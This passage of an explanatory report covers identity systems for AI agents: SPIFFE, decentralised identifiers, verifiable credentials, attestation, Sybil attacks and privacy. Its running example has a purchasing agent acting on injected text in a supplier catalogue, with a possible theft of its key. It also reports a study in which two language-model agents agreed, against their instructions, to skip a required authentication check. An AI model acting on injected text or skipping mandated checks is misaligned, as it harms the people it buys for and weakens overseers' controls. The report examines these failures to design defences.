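| Provisioning | Attestation, issue and renewal through SPIRE |
| Authentication | Mutual TLS or signed requests |
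| Authorisation | Limited grants of access, mainly through OAuth |
| Monitoring and remediation | Audit logs, and withdrawal of access when something goes wrong |

Policy and compliance run alongside all six layers. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a careful check of B's spending limit achieves little if the glove script can obtain B's SVID.

AIMS requires each agent to have exactly one workload identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name. SPIFFE itself allows a process to have several names. Each certificate holds only one, but the Workload API can give a process several certificates, with hints such as "internal" and "external" to show when to use each. Under AIMS, B could not use one name inside the university and another with suppliers. This makes its actions easier to collect from different logs but somewhat reduces privacy. Several identical copies of B may still share one identifier.

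The draft is much less strict about attestation. Evidence about an agent's software and environment can determine whether it gets a credential, which identifier it gets and how long the credential lasts, and riskier systems may need several independent kinds of evidence. But AIMS does not prescribe any particular kind. One organisation could comply using measurements from a security chip and another using an operator's assertion, and a valid credential would not necessarily show an outsider which was used.

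The WIMSE group adopted the July text by Kasselman and colleagues despite some objections to treating agents as workloads. At the July meeting, one participant said "I don't believe all Agents are workload" and asked whether a program that has only a client name and a secret would count. Another declined to support the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. The objection to treating agents as workloads is strongest for hosted agents, because if a platform runs many customers' agents inside one process, the operating system can attest only to that process. Under Carleton's proposal for such platforms, the platform signs a statement for each agent, and the recipient relies on the platform's records to tell the agents apart.

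The AIMS rule that keeps credentials away from the language model also covers any credentials that the agent's tools need. With SPIFFE, the university cannot follow this rule just by leaving the keys out of the model's input, because the Workload API supplies unencrypted X.509 private keys, without a password, to any process with the right properties. If B lets its model write and run commands under B's own account and program image, an injected command could request B's SVID and send the key to an attacker. The university would need to run such commands in a separate environment that matches no registration entry and has no access to B's memory.

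Even with that separation, attestation would not have detected anything wrong with Ana's order. The selectors cover B's namespace, account and program image, and none of these changed when B read the passage in C's catalogue. The helper would have renewed B's certificate at 09:30 whether or not the model was following the supplier's text. B may load its standing instructions from a database after it starts, and its model may run on another company's servers, so the hash of the program image may not cover either. An SVID can help to show that the university's purchasing program placed the order, but it is not evidence of what the model had read or what it will do next.

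### Federation between two trust domains

B also deals with C, which belongs to the supplier's trust domain, `supplier.example`. B's trust bundle contains only the university's keys, so B cannot check C's certificate. SPIFFE solves this with federation, in which two trust domains exchange their bundles.

Each side publishes its bundle at a secure web address, and the other side's SPIRE server fetches it regularly. The helper on machine 17 then passes the supplier's bundle to B through the Workload API. When C presents a certificate, B reads the trust domain from C's name and checks the certificate using only that domain's keys. If B has no bundle for the domain, it must treat C as untrusted.

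B must keep the bundles apart. If it pooled all the keys, the supplier's authority could sign a certificate in the name of the university's finance office, and B would accept it. X.509 can restrict an authority to its own names, but according to SPIFFE, many software libraries do not support this restriction.

Each server must also verify that it is fetching the right bundle. AGNTCY's *Federation Bundle Profiles*, the documentation for a directory of agents, compares two methods. The first uses an ordinary website certificate, and SPIFFE's *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* explains that the operator must then own the web domain. The second uses a SPIFFE certificate, so each side needs a copy of the other's bundle before the first fetch. For later key changes, SPIFFE recommends publishing the new key three to five refresh intervals before using it, or 30 to 50 minutes if the supplier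 asks others to refresh every ten minutes.

Once federation works, B can verify that C is the program that the supplier calls its sales agent. The supplier can verify B's name in the same way, but it should be more careful with anything else in the university's credentials. Suppose B's SVID contained a field stating that Ana had approved the order. The supplier could check that the university's authority had signed the field, but not that anyone had asked Ana. SPIFFE's standard describes a similar case, in which one company tells another that a shared customer has logged in. It warns that a compromised trust domain could make this claim about any customer.

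Federation also requires the two operators to configure the domain name, the bundle's address and the method of checking it before the first fetch. A university can do this for its main suppliers, but hardly for every shop that B might find online. The IETF's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026), another draft, would let a program find a trust domain's keys from its name alone. By design, it does not settle whether anyone should trust the domain. If a fraudster registered a convincing web domain and published keys for it, B could confirm that a sales agent belonged to that domain, but not that a real supplier ran the domain.

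## How can agents of different organisations identify each other?

SPIFFE federation lets B check C's certificate only after the two operators have exchanged keys. If the university has never dealt with the supplier, each agent needs a way to find the other's public key and a reason to believe that the key belongs to a real university or supplier. Decentralised identifiers help the agents find the keys. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements by an issuer about a subject, can provide evidence of who owns them.

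### What a decentralised identifier is

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, defines the format of a decentralised identifier (DID) and of the document of public keys that it leads to. A DID has three parts separated by colons: the letters `did`, the name of a method, and a string that has a meaning within that method. B's might be:

`did:web:university.example:agents:b`

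A DID method is a set of rules for creating, looking up, changing and deactivating one kind of DID. The method here is `web`, which keeps the document on an ordinary website. Engineers call the lookup "resolution". B's DID might resolve to this document, with the public key shortened:

```
{
  "@context": "https://www.w3.org/ns/did/v1.1",
  "id": "did:web:university.example:agents:b",
  "authentication": [{
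    "id": "did:web:university.example:agents:b#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:university.example:agents:b",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk…"
  }]
}
```

The `authentication` entry lists the key that B can use to prove that it is the agent with this DID. The document does not describe what B is or what it may buy.

*Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the subject of a DID, which is whatever the DID names, from its controller, which is whoever can change the DID's document. Here the subject is B, and the controller is probably the university's IT office. Anyone can create a DID without permission, so having one isn't evidence of good standing.

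Version 1.0 of the decentralised identifier (DID) specification became an official web standard on 19 July 2022 (W3C, 2022). Version 1.1 became a Candidate Recommendation on 5 March 2026. At this stage, W3C asks developers to try out the specification and wants at least two working implementations of each machine-testable feature. Version 1.1 also has to wait for a companion specification on resolution, which reached the same stage on 6 August, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026).

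### How B proves that it controls its DID

Anyone can copy B's DID into a message, so C asks for proof:

1. C turns the DID into a web address by replacing the colons after `did:web:` with slashes and adding a file name. The result is `https://university.example/agents/b/did.json`.
2. C fetches the document over a secure connection and confirms that its `id` matches the DID.
3. C sends B a challenge, which is a random value that C has never used before.
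4. B signs the challenge together with the name of C's site, `supplier.example`.
5. C checks the signature with the public key in the document, and checks that the challenge and the site name are the right ones.

The fresh challenge stops anyone from reusing an old signature. Including the site name also prevents a fraudulent shop from posing as B to the real supplier. If B contacts the shop and the shop passes on a challenge from the supplier, B's signature will contain the shop's name and the supplier will reject it.

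A DID document can also list separate keys for separate purposes, such as logging in and signing statements about others. C should accept a login only from a key listed under `authentication`.

If B's key leaks, the controller can put a new one in the document and keep the same DID. This is called key rotation, and it doesn't require a certificate authority. But it can make old signatures harder to check. Suppose B signs the order for 100 boxes in March and the university rotates B's key in May. An auditor who fetches the document in June finds only the new key, which doesn't match the signature on the order. According to Sporny and colleagues, checking such a signature by cryptography alone requires a DID method that can supply earlier versions of the document and their dates.

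### Four ways to publish a key

| Method | What others must trust | Can the key change? | Can others check earlier keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | The holder's care of a single key | No | There is only ever one key |
| did:web | The domain name system, the web server and anyone who can edit the file | Yes, by replacing the file | Not from the method itself |
| did:webvh | The holders of the update keys, and the web server to supply the full log | Yes, with a signed log entry | Yes, back to the first entry |
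| did:ethr | The Ethereum blockchain and the server used to read it | Yes, with a signed transaction | Yes, on the public blockchain |

With did:key, the identifier is the public key itself in a standard encoding, so C can work out the document without contacting any server. But nobody can replace or deactivate a stolen key, and the W3C Credentials Community Group strongly discourages using did:key for interactions that last weeks or months. B could reasonably create a did:key identifier for a single purchase and then discard it.

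The did:web method is easy to adopt because an organisation needs only a web server. Trust Over IP's *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023) points out its main weakness, which is that anyone who replaces the DID document can completely hijack the DID. Trust Over IP was promoting a rival method, but the W3C Credentials Community Group, which publishes did:web, also leaves the protection of the file entirely to whoever runs the website. It adds that when a DID includes a path, a valid signature shows who controls the file at that path, not that the domain's operator holds the key. A student with a personal page on `university.example` might be able to publish a DID document there, and its DID would look much like B's.

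*The did:webvh DID Method* (Curran, Jordan and colleagues) adds a verifiable history to did:web. The web server holds a log with one entry for each version of the document, and an authorised key must sign every change. The DID contains a string derived from the first entry, so an intruder on the server cannot substitute a new log under the same DID. The controller can also commit to its next keys in advance, so that someone who steals the current key cannot take over the DID. An intruder could still delete the latest entries and serve an older version of the log. Optional "watchers", which provide another source of the data, can help reveal this.

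Ledger-based methods store changes to a DID document on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Two Blockchain-based Recommended DID Methods* (2026) describes did:ethr, which treats any Ethereum address as a DID. The initial document contains only the key for that address. Later changes are signed transactions, so anyone who can read the blockchain can see each key rotation.

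### How the university vouches for B

A successful challenge shows that B controls a DID, but C still doesn't know whether the university is responsible for B or a student set it up. A verifiable credential from the university can show that the university is responsible. The university is the issuer, B is the holder, which stores the credential, and C is the verifier. The university does not have to be online or take part when C checks the credential. W3C made version 2.0 of the data model for these credentials a standard in May 2025.

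Suppose B's credential states that the university operates B as a purchasing agent. It names `did:web:university.example` as the issuer and B's DID as the subject, and it is valid for December 2026. When B asks C for a price, C replies with a challenge and a request for evidence of who operates B. B puts the credential and the challenge into a verifiable presentation, which is a package that the holder signs, and sends it to C. C then makes these checks:

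| Check, in order | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The key in B's DID document verifies the signature on the presentation | Someone has copied the credential but does not have B's key |
| The challenge is the one that C just sent | Someone is replaying an old presentation |
| The issuer is on C's list of trusted issuers | B, or a stranger, has vouched for B |
| The university's key verifies the signature on the credential | Someone has forged or altered the credential |
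| The subject of the credential is B's DID | B is presenting another agent's credential |
| Today's date falls within the period of validity | The credential has expired |
| The issuer has not revoked the credential | The university has dismissed B since issuing it |

The first six checks follow the procedure in *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. That procedure does not include a revocation check, so a verifier that followed it exactly would accept B's credential until the end of December even if the university had withdrawn it on the second.

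W3C has a separate standard for revocation, the Bitstring Status List. The university gives B's credential a position, say 4,217, in a long list of bits, then signs and publishes the list. A 0 at that position means the credential has not been revoked. To revoke it, the university changes the bit to 1. C downloads the whole list, which has at least 131,072 positions, so the university does not learn which credential C is checking. If C keeps a copy of the list for an hour to save time, it may not learn of a revocation for up to an hour.

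Revoking a credential is separate from rotating a key. B's credential identifies B by its DID rather than its key, so the credential remains usable when the key changes. The university should replace the key in the DID document if the key has leaked, and revoke the credential if B no longer buys for the university.

B should ask for the same kind of evidence about C, such as a credential from a company register. After both checks, C can reasonably conclude that the university operates B, and B can conclude that a registered company operates C.

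### When the language model runs the procedure

An ordinary program can make all seven checks without a language model. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Berlin tested how well a language model could manage the process. They built two security domains with two agents each and recorded the agents' keys on a public test ledger run by the province of British Columbia. Software tools did the signing and verification. The model followed written instructions about the order of the steps, called the tools, and passed credentials between the tools and the other agent. The researchers chose this design partly because a model can also judge claims written in ordinary language, which a fixed program cannot easily do.

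The experiment covered three processes. In the first two, agents within one domain authenticated each other, and one then issued a credential to the other. The first process used the agent-building software LangChain, and the second used AutoGen. In the third, agents from different domains authenticated each other over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. The paper mentions five models but names only four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model was run 100 times on each of the first two processes and 10 times on the third, for a total of 840 runs across the four named models.

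Completion rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 finished the second and third processes nearly every time but often failed at the first, although the instructions were largely the same. Some agents asked again for data they had already received. Others waited indefinitely after a successful authentication, or disagreed with their partner about which step came next. Models also left out required fields or misspelled attributes when copying credentials, so the signatures no longer matched. Some failures had nothing to do with the model, such as when the software could not look up a reference inside a credential.

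All but one of these failures were safe, because the process stopped or a signature check failed. In the unsafe case, one agent failed to authenticate itself while a credential was being issued within a single domain, and the two agents agreed, against their instructions, that checking the other one was enough. If the unchecked agent was the one requesting the credential, it could have obtained a genuine credential that later verifiers would accept.

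Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on their implementation and do not show that leaving such procedures to a model is fundamentally impractical. The cross-domain results rest on only ten runs per model, and all four models are now old. Newer models would probably copy credentials correctly much more often, but another agent could still persuade them to skip a check, which it couldn't do to a fixed program. The team plans to move credential handling into fixed code. The model would still start conversations, decide whether to share a credential and interpret claims.

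The fixed code would also be faster, because calls to the models took most of the time. Looking up DIDs on the ledger and running the tools took less than 1% of the total.

### Checking an agent's state as well

Like an SVID, a verifiable credential can go out of date, so Xu and colleagues try to add evidence about an agent's condition at the time of the exchange. In AgentDID, each agent has two key pairs. Its controller keeps an administrative key for changing the DID document, and the agent uses an operational key for everyday signatures, so someone who steals the operational key cannot change the document.

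Issuers then provide credentials about the agent's origin, model, tools and compliance with regulations. An issuer is supposed to check these details before signing, for example by calling each tool that the agent claims to have, or by looking for a hidden statistical mark in the agent's text to confirm which model wrote it. The issuer in the prototype only fills in a template and signs it, so the experiments do not test these checks.

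After the identity checks, the verifier can run two more tests. In the readiness probe, it sets a small task, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash of the text. A quick, correct answer shows that the agent is online and can use its tools. In the context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation so far. If the hashes differ, one of the agents has lost or changed part of its record.

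Xu and colleagues ran the system on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering one DID | 15.37 seconds |
| Estimated cost on the main Ethereum network | $0.88 |
| Average size of a credential | 1.23 KB |
| Identity checks | About 6.5 seconds |
| Identity checks, readiness probe and context check together | About 13.5 seconds |
| Completed procedures per second, with 1 pair of agents | 0.07 |
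| Completed procedures per second, with 50 pairs at once | 3.25 |

The total time stayed at about 13.5 seconds from one pair to fifty, which is encouraging, but the paper's question is how to manage the identities of millions of agents, and fifty pairs is a very small test of that. Most of the identity-check time was spent waiting for the blockchain. To reduce this wait, the prototype keeps DID documents in memory, so a verifier might still accept an old key for a while after it has been replaced.

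Xu and colleagues also prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing the checks with a false identity or state. They assume that issuers do their work correctly, and they define readiness only as the behaviour that the probe can observe. Both tests, like attestation, would have missed the problem with Ana's order, because B was online with working tools and the catalogue passage was part of the conversation that both agents would have hashed.

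### Objections to decentralised identifiers

A DID proves control of a key but does not identify who holds it. Sporny and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that in high-stakes cases proof of control should be only one of several factors. They argue that it is still much better than a password, because the secret never leaves its owner. They also note that what a DID refers to can change over time. A sole trader who forms a company may keep the same DID, although the tax authority now treats the business as a different entity. Similarly, the university could replace B's model and instructions without changing B's DID.

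Another criticism, which is largely true, is that the system only moves trust from certificate authorities to the issuers of credentials. As with SPIFFE trust domains, a fraudster could register a convincing web domain, then issue an agent a credential that passes every check except the one against C's list of trusted issuers. Somebody at the supplier has to decide who belongs on that list. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call the choice of issuers an unresolved problem. They suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which provides for official lists of trusted issuers, to agents that act for people and companies. Even without such lists, the supplier benefits because it needs to recognise only the university, not each of its agents, and can trust different issuers for different claims.

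Google, Apple and Mozilla made a more practical objection when they formally opposed version 1.0 of the DID specification in 2021. It standardised the format of DIDs but no methods, so two products could both comply and still be unable to resolve each other's identifiers. Sporny and colleagues compare methods to the schemes at the start of web addresses, such as `http`, and point out that no browser has to support every scheme. Mozilla also objected to the energy that some blockchains use. Ethereum has since cut its energy use by more than 99%, which removes most of that complaint for did:ethr. W3C overruled the objections in June 2022, but asked for standard methods as the next step.

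The complaint about compatibility has held up better. Trust Over IP's *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* (2025) record that the market was supposed to choose between methods but instead produced more than 200. Minutes from W3C (2025) describe a plan to standardise at least one method in each of three classes (web-based, ephemeral and fully decentralised). The planners put did:webvh in two of the classes because they were not sure where it belonged. Champin (2025), a W3C staff member, wrote in December that the charter for this work was stuck because the group lacked a second chair. The Decentralized Identity Foundation recommends methods that have worked in production, but says that a recommendation is not a certification.

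The use of decentralised identifiers (DIDs) for AI agents is at an early stage. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #67* (2026) reports that a demonstration of tracing agents with DIDs drew attention at a recent identity workshop. It also mentions that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has a new focus group on identity for humans and AI agents, with its first meeting planned for 30 November.

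### Choosing between DIDs and simpler systems

An agent that only needs to show which organisation runs it may not need a DID. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, lets an operator publish its agents' public keys at a fixed address on its own domain. The agent signs each request with HTTP Message Signatures and includes a header that names the domain. The website fetches the keys from that domain and checks the signature and its expiry time. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025.

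Web Bot Auth, like did:web, relies on control of a domain. It is simpler because it has one format and one place to look, but it carries less information. If an operator uses one key for all its agents, the signature identifies the operator but not the agent or customer behind a request. The signature must cover the name of the website, but covering the hash of the content, which would protect the number of boxes, is optional.

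| | SPIFFE federation | Web Bot Auth | DIDs with verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before first contact | Each operator configures the other's keys | The agent's operator publishes its keys | The agent collects credentials, and the verifier chooses issuers |
| What the recipient learns | Which workload in a known trust domain is calling | Which web domain stands behind the request | What a trusted issuer states about the agent |
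| Can a third party vouch for the agent? | No | No | Yes |
| Best suited to | Regular partners | Agents that visit public websites | Strangers who need facts from someone else |

Federation is probably the best choice for the handful of suppliers that the university uses every week. Its short-lived certificates identify each agent, and the initial configuration is worth the effort because it serves many orders. If B compares prices at dozens of unfamiliar shops, Web Bot Auth is more practical, and B can identify each shop by its ordinary website certificate. The university can also combine the two systems, using SPIFFE identities internally and signed web requests externally.

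DIDs with credentials involve more work than the other options, but they make two things easier. First, an agent can keep its identifier when it moves to another provider, unless the DID method ties the identifier to the old provider's domain. The Decentralized Identity Foundation is planning a working group on personal agents that people could move in this way, much as they can move a domain name between registrars. Second, an agent can show a stranger a statement from someone other than its operator. For example, if the supplier offers tax-free prices to research institutions, B could present a credential from the tax authority, so C would not have to rely on the university's own claim that it qualifies.

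## What should be identified, and how much should it reveal?

The university can attach a certificate or a DID to almost anything, including the language model inside B, the purchasing program, a single running copy of that program, Ana's job, the university, and Ana. The choice determines which questions an auditor can answer later and how much the supplier learns about the people behind an order.

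| What the identifier names | Question it helps to answer | How long it lasts | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which software acted? (in part) | Until the developer retrains or replaces it | Thousands of unrelated agents use the same model |
| Software package (program, instructions, tools) | Which software acted? | Until someone changes any part of it | Someone edits the instructions but keeps the version number |
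| Running copy | Which running copy? | Seconds to months | Several copies share a key |
| Task | Under whose authority? | Until the job ends | An agent mixes two jobs, or splits one without recording it |
| Operator | Who operates it? | Years | A platform runs many customers' agents under its own name |
| User | Under whose authority? | Years | The agent borrows a login, or several people share one agent |

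None of the six shows what caused the agent to act as it did. The long-lived identifiers are good for permissions and reputation but poor for finding a particular action. The university's name, for example, covers every order it has ever placed. The name of a running copy may cover only one morning's orders, but the copy may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

Existing standards are often vague about which of these they name. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers in a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. A client identifier is the name a program uses when it asks for access to an account. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, explains that OAuth was originally designed for developers to register a program with each service in advance.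 Under the later method of dynamic registration, a program registers itself when it first contacts a service. Ten copies of a program could therefore have one client identifier under the old method and ten under the new one. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, propose using the web address of a document about the program as its identifier. This again identifies the software, so identifying an individual copy requires some other mechanism.

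The OAuth group had already discussed the wider problem in September. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings on whether the group's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement.

### Ten copies of B

Suppose the university runs ten copies of B on five machines, two per machine, all under the SPIFFE name for `agent-b`. The supplier sees one customer and needs only one rule for it. SPIRE's helper gives both copies on a machine the same certificate and key, so an auditor can use the signature on the order for 100 boxes to identify the machine, but not which of its two copies placed the order. To find the copy that read the catalogue passage, the auditor needs B's log to include a copy number beside each order.

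The university could instead give every copy its own name, from `agent-b/1` to `agent-b/10`. It could then shut off one faulty copy while the other nine kept buying. But the supplier would have to recognise ten names, and more whenever the hosting system added copies. For B, one name for permissions and a copy number in the logs is probably better. Shutting off one copy would hardly have helped Ana, because the other nine would probably have followed the same passage if they had opened the same catalogue.

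Copying is more serious when an intruder does it, because a copy of B's memory includes B's private key. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware.

### A sub-agent that lives for thirty seconds

B may also start agents of its own, such as a sub-agent that compares prices at five shops and finishes in thirty seconds. If the sub-agent uses B's credential, nobody can tell the two apart by the credential alone. If it gets an ordinary one-hour certificate, the certificate stays valid for fifty-nine and a half minutes after the sub-agent finishes, and anyone who has copied the key can use it during that time. An administrator also can't write a registration entry by hand for every program that runs for half a minute.

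A one-minute credential that names B as the parent would work better. It can expire as long as the university keeps a record of the sub-agent's identifier, parent, task number, and start and stop times. Flanagan uses sub-agents to ask what a service needs to know, and warns against assuming that everyone in a transaction needs all the information. A shop that quotes a price hardly needs to know that a sub-agent asked for it, although the university does.

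The identifier also has to stay unique after the sub-agent has gone. If a platform numbers its sub-agents from 1 to 20 and then starts again, an auditor investigating a March order may look up number 7 in June and find an unrelated program. Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant avoids this because the platform never reassigns an identifier.

The August version of Carleton's draft explains why such identifiers are needed. Customers create agents for each chat channel, code repository or pipeline, but the people who create them usually can't issue credentials for outside services, so all the agents share one credential. Under the draft, a service approves the customer's issuer once and then must not reject an agent merely because its identifier is new. Renaming an agent must not change its identifier, and nobody may use the display name for attribution, as Ash mistakenly did on Discord.

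A platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it. The August version has no way to tell a service that an identifier is permanently retired, so the service cannot distinguish a retired agent from an idle one. The November version adds co-authors from OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, but it is still an exploratory draft and does not represent any of their employers.

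### A model update halfway through a task

At 09:20, B starts work on Ana's request using one version of its language model. At 09:25 the company that hosts the model switches to a newer version, and at 09:31 that version chooses to order 100 boxes. B's process has not restarted, so its name and program image stay the same. An auditor who asks which software acted should learn which model version handled each part of the job.

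If B's name contained a hash of the model, the name would change at 09:25. B would lose its permissions in the middle of the job, and the supplier would see a new customer. If the name leaves the model out, it covers two models that might react differently to the same catalogue. The university can keep the stable name and record the model's version beside every action, if the host reports it. It can also ask the host for a fixed version and change versions only between tasks.

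The instructions need a version number too. Otsuka and colleagues observe that most identity-related weaknesses arise in an agent's configuration, where an attacker can inject instructions or abuse access to tools without altering the model.

### Can hardware show which model is running?

The version number in B's log is only the host's report. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, also gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

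Hardware attestation could provide stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the machine's administrator cannot normally read, and can sign a statement about what went into it. In simplified form:

1. When the protected area starts, a register *R* in the processor contains only zeros.
2. Before each new component runs, the software already running computes its hash. The processor then replaces *R* with H(*R* ‖ H(component)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data.
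3. After B's program, model weights and instructions have loaded, *R* depends on all three and on their order. Nobody can return it to an earlier value without a restart.
4. B creates a key pair inside the protected memory.
5. The supplier sends a fresh random number. The processor signs *R*, the random number and B's public key, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
6. The supplier checks the signature and compares *R* with the value it expects for the approved components.

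Changing a single weight would give a different *R*. If the check succeeds, the supplier also knows that later signatures made with B's key come from this particular copy, as long as the key stays in the protected memory.

The supplier still needs to know which value of *R* is right. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without publishing the weights, but the hash would be of little use unless someone had tested the model it identifies. If B's model runs at another company, B's own processor can attest only to B's program, and the other company has to attest to its machines as well. The evidence also depends on the processor's manufacturer and on physical security. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated server processors by connecting the memory to a device they had built for under $1,000.

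Like process attestation, this would have missed the catalogue passage, which left *R* unchanged.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to identify the model without special hardware. Their scheme, ABCD, has four layers:

| Layer | What it records | In B's case |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fingerprint | A hash of the model, and where the model came from | The version that the university approved |
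| Behavioural fingerprint | Measurements of how the agent performs over time | How B usually handles orders |
| Cryptographic identity | A DID and its keys | B's DID |
| Delegation | A time-limited grant from a responsible person | The purchasing manager's approval |

The scheme is meant to catch an operator who registers a valid DID, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. A program can send the approved hash while running something else, so without trusted hardware, detection depends mostly on the behavioural layer. That layer has to tolerate some variation, because a model can give different outputs to identical inputs. A substitute that misbehaves only when it reads one particular catalogue might never stray far enough from the usual measurements for anyone to notice.

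### One owner, thousands of agents

Suppose the supplier's shop displays ratings from buyers' agents. The supplier could create 5,000 agents, give each a free did:key identifier, and have them all praise its pipette tips. Every signature would be valid, and the hardware could attest correctly to every agent.

John Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about networks of computers that do not know one another. In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities as if they were independent. Douceur examined whether a network could prevent this by testing each identity's resources. For example, a network might give all identities the same ten seconds to solve a puzzle each, with puzzles that take the weakest permitted computer the full ten seconds. An attacker with ρ times that computer's power can still answer for ρ identities, rounded down, so 1,000 times the power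 lets it pass as 1,000 participants. If the network tests identities at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and present any number of identities.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many parties, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. Agents make these attacks cheaper. Ramil and colleagues assume an attacker who can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, which seems right given Xu and colleagues' low estimate for registering a DID on Ethereum. OAuth's dynamic registration has the same weakness. Parecki objects that it leaves the service to make every trust decision with nothing to base it on and no real link to the developer.

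An owner can also use free identifiers one after another, dropping each when it gains a bad reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet at random and can take a new name whenever they like. Each member can gain by cheating a partner, but everyone does better if all cooperate. If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could start afresh after every deal. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting worse treatment until they have built up a record. They proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium of this game sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues.

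Placing only small orders with new suppliers can deter cheating, but it also costs honest suppliers money. Suppose a dishonest supplier gains €1,000 by cheating a buyer and pays €1 for a new identifier. Cheating and starting again is then very profitable. If buyers' caution costs each new supplier €40 in lost profit on each of its first thirty orders, starting again costs €1,201 and is no longer worthwhile. But every honest new supplier also loses €1,200.

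### Making identifiers harder to discard

A fee works much like dues. At €10 per identifier, the 5,000 false buyers would cost €50,000. Friedman and Resnick note that a fee also keeps out honest participants who expect to earn little. A deposit is easier on them because they get it back if they behave. Ramil and colleagues include collateral in their delegation layer.

If agents have a registered owner, creating new ones can stay free because the reputation belongs to the owner. If B misbehaves, suppliers can hold it against the university, which can't replace its own name as easily as B's. Carleton's draft makes this possible by requiring a separate issuer for each customer. A service that meets hundreds of unfamiliar agents can then count them together and, if necessary, refuse the customer they belong to. Parecki suggests domain ownership as a sign of who is behind a program, although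 domains are cheap to replace.

A service can also set limits per person rather than per agent. If Moltbook had counted one vote per owner, its 1.5 million agents would have had about 17,000 votes in total. But somebody must check that the owners are different people, which requires the kind of central authority that Douceur described.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to do this without revealing who everyone is. An intermediary gives each person one pseudonym for a particular area of activity, and that pseudonym can't be replaced. The intermediary uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the pseudonym without seeing it, so it knows who has received a pseudonym but not which one. However, the system can't stop people from selling or lending their pseudonyms, and a person who makes one bad mistake is stuck with the record.

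### What a stable identifier reveals

Suppose Ana also uses A at home, to order medicine, look for a flat and apply for a job elsewhere. If A shows the same DID each time, the pharmacy, the landlord and the recruiter can match their records without knowing her name. A single delivery address would then be enough to identify her. The university might be able to learn about the job application in the same way.

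Web tracking already reveals information about people, but agents can reveal more. Flanagan contrasts a record of visits to several airline websites with an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. The visits show an interest in flying, while the instruction also reveals the traveller's health, budget and plans, and what they were willing to leave to a program.

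Businesses have the same problem when they negotiate. If B shows C a credential with a €5,000 limit, C learns how much B can spend, although Ana wanted to spend only €380. C could use this to quote higher prices or recommend larger packs.

### Ways to reveal less

*Pairwise identifiers* give an agent a different name at each service. A's platform could compute each name as H(service ‖ account ‖ secret), where only the platform knows the secret. The pharmacy would recognise A on its next visit, but could not match its name for A with the landlord's. A also needs a different key for each service, because a shared public key would link its records as a shared name would. Even with separate names and keys, services could still link the records if A gave them the same delivery address or payment card.

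These names make abuse harder to trace. If A cheats the pharmacy, the landlord gets no warning, and an investigator needs the platform's help to connect the two records. If the platform has deleted its secret, connecting them may be impossible.

*Selective disclosure* lets an agent show part of a credential and hide the rest. The IETF's SPICE group, which is the subject of Flanagan (2026), in *SPICE*, includes it in its work on credential standards. One common method uses hashes:

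1. The university writes each fact about B separately, such as "operated by the university" and "may spend up to €5,000". It adds a different random value, called a salt, to each fact and hashes the result.
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives B the signed list, the facts and the salts.
3. B sends C the signed list, along with the fact about its operator and the salt for that fact.
4. C hashes the fact with its salt, finds the result in the list and checks the university's signature.

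The other facts stay hidden because their hashes are salted. Without salts, C could hash guesses such as "may spend up to €1,000" and "may spend up to €2,000" until one matched. To let B show C that it can afford an order without revealing its exact limit, the university can include several smaller facts, such as "may spend at least €500", and B can reveal only the one it needs.

This method hides facts, but two suppliers can still recognise the same signed list. The university can prevent that by issuing a batch of credentials and having B use each one once. Hiding facts also limits C's records to what B chose to show. An auditor with only those records may be able to establish that the university operated the buyer, but not who asked for the order.

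With *escrowed identity*, Ana's agent uses a pseudonym, and a third party stores the link to her name and reveals it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This works like the licence plate in Chan and colleagues' comparison. Of these methods, it preserves the most traceability, but tracing is slower and depends on the third party keeping good records and cooperating across borders. Ana also has to trust the third party not to misuse the link or let a hacker steal it. The third party can reduce that risk by splitting the decryption key among three organisations so that any two must agree to use it, but an investigator then has to persuade two of them.

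### Should agents have to identify themselves?

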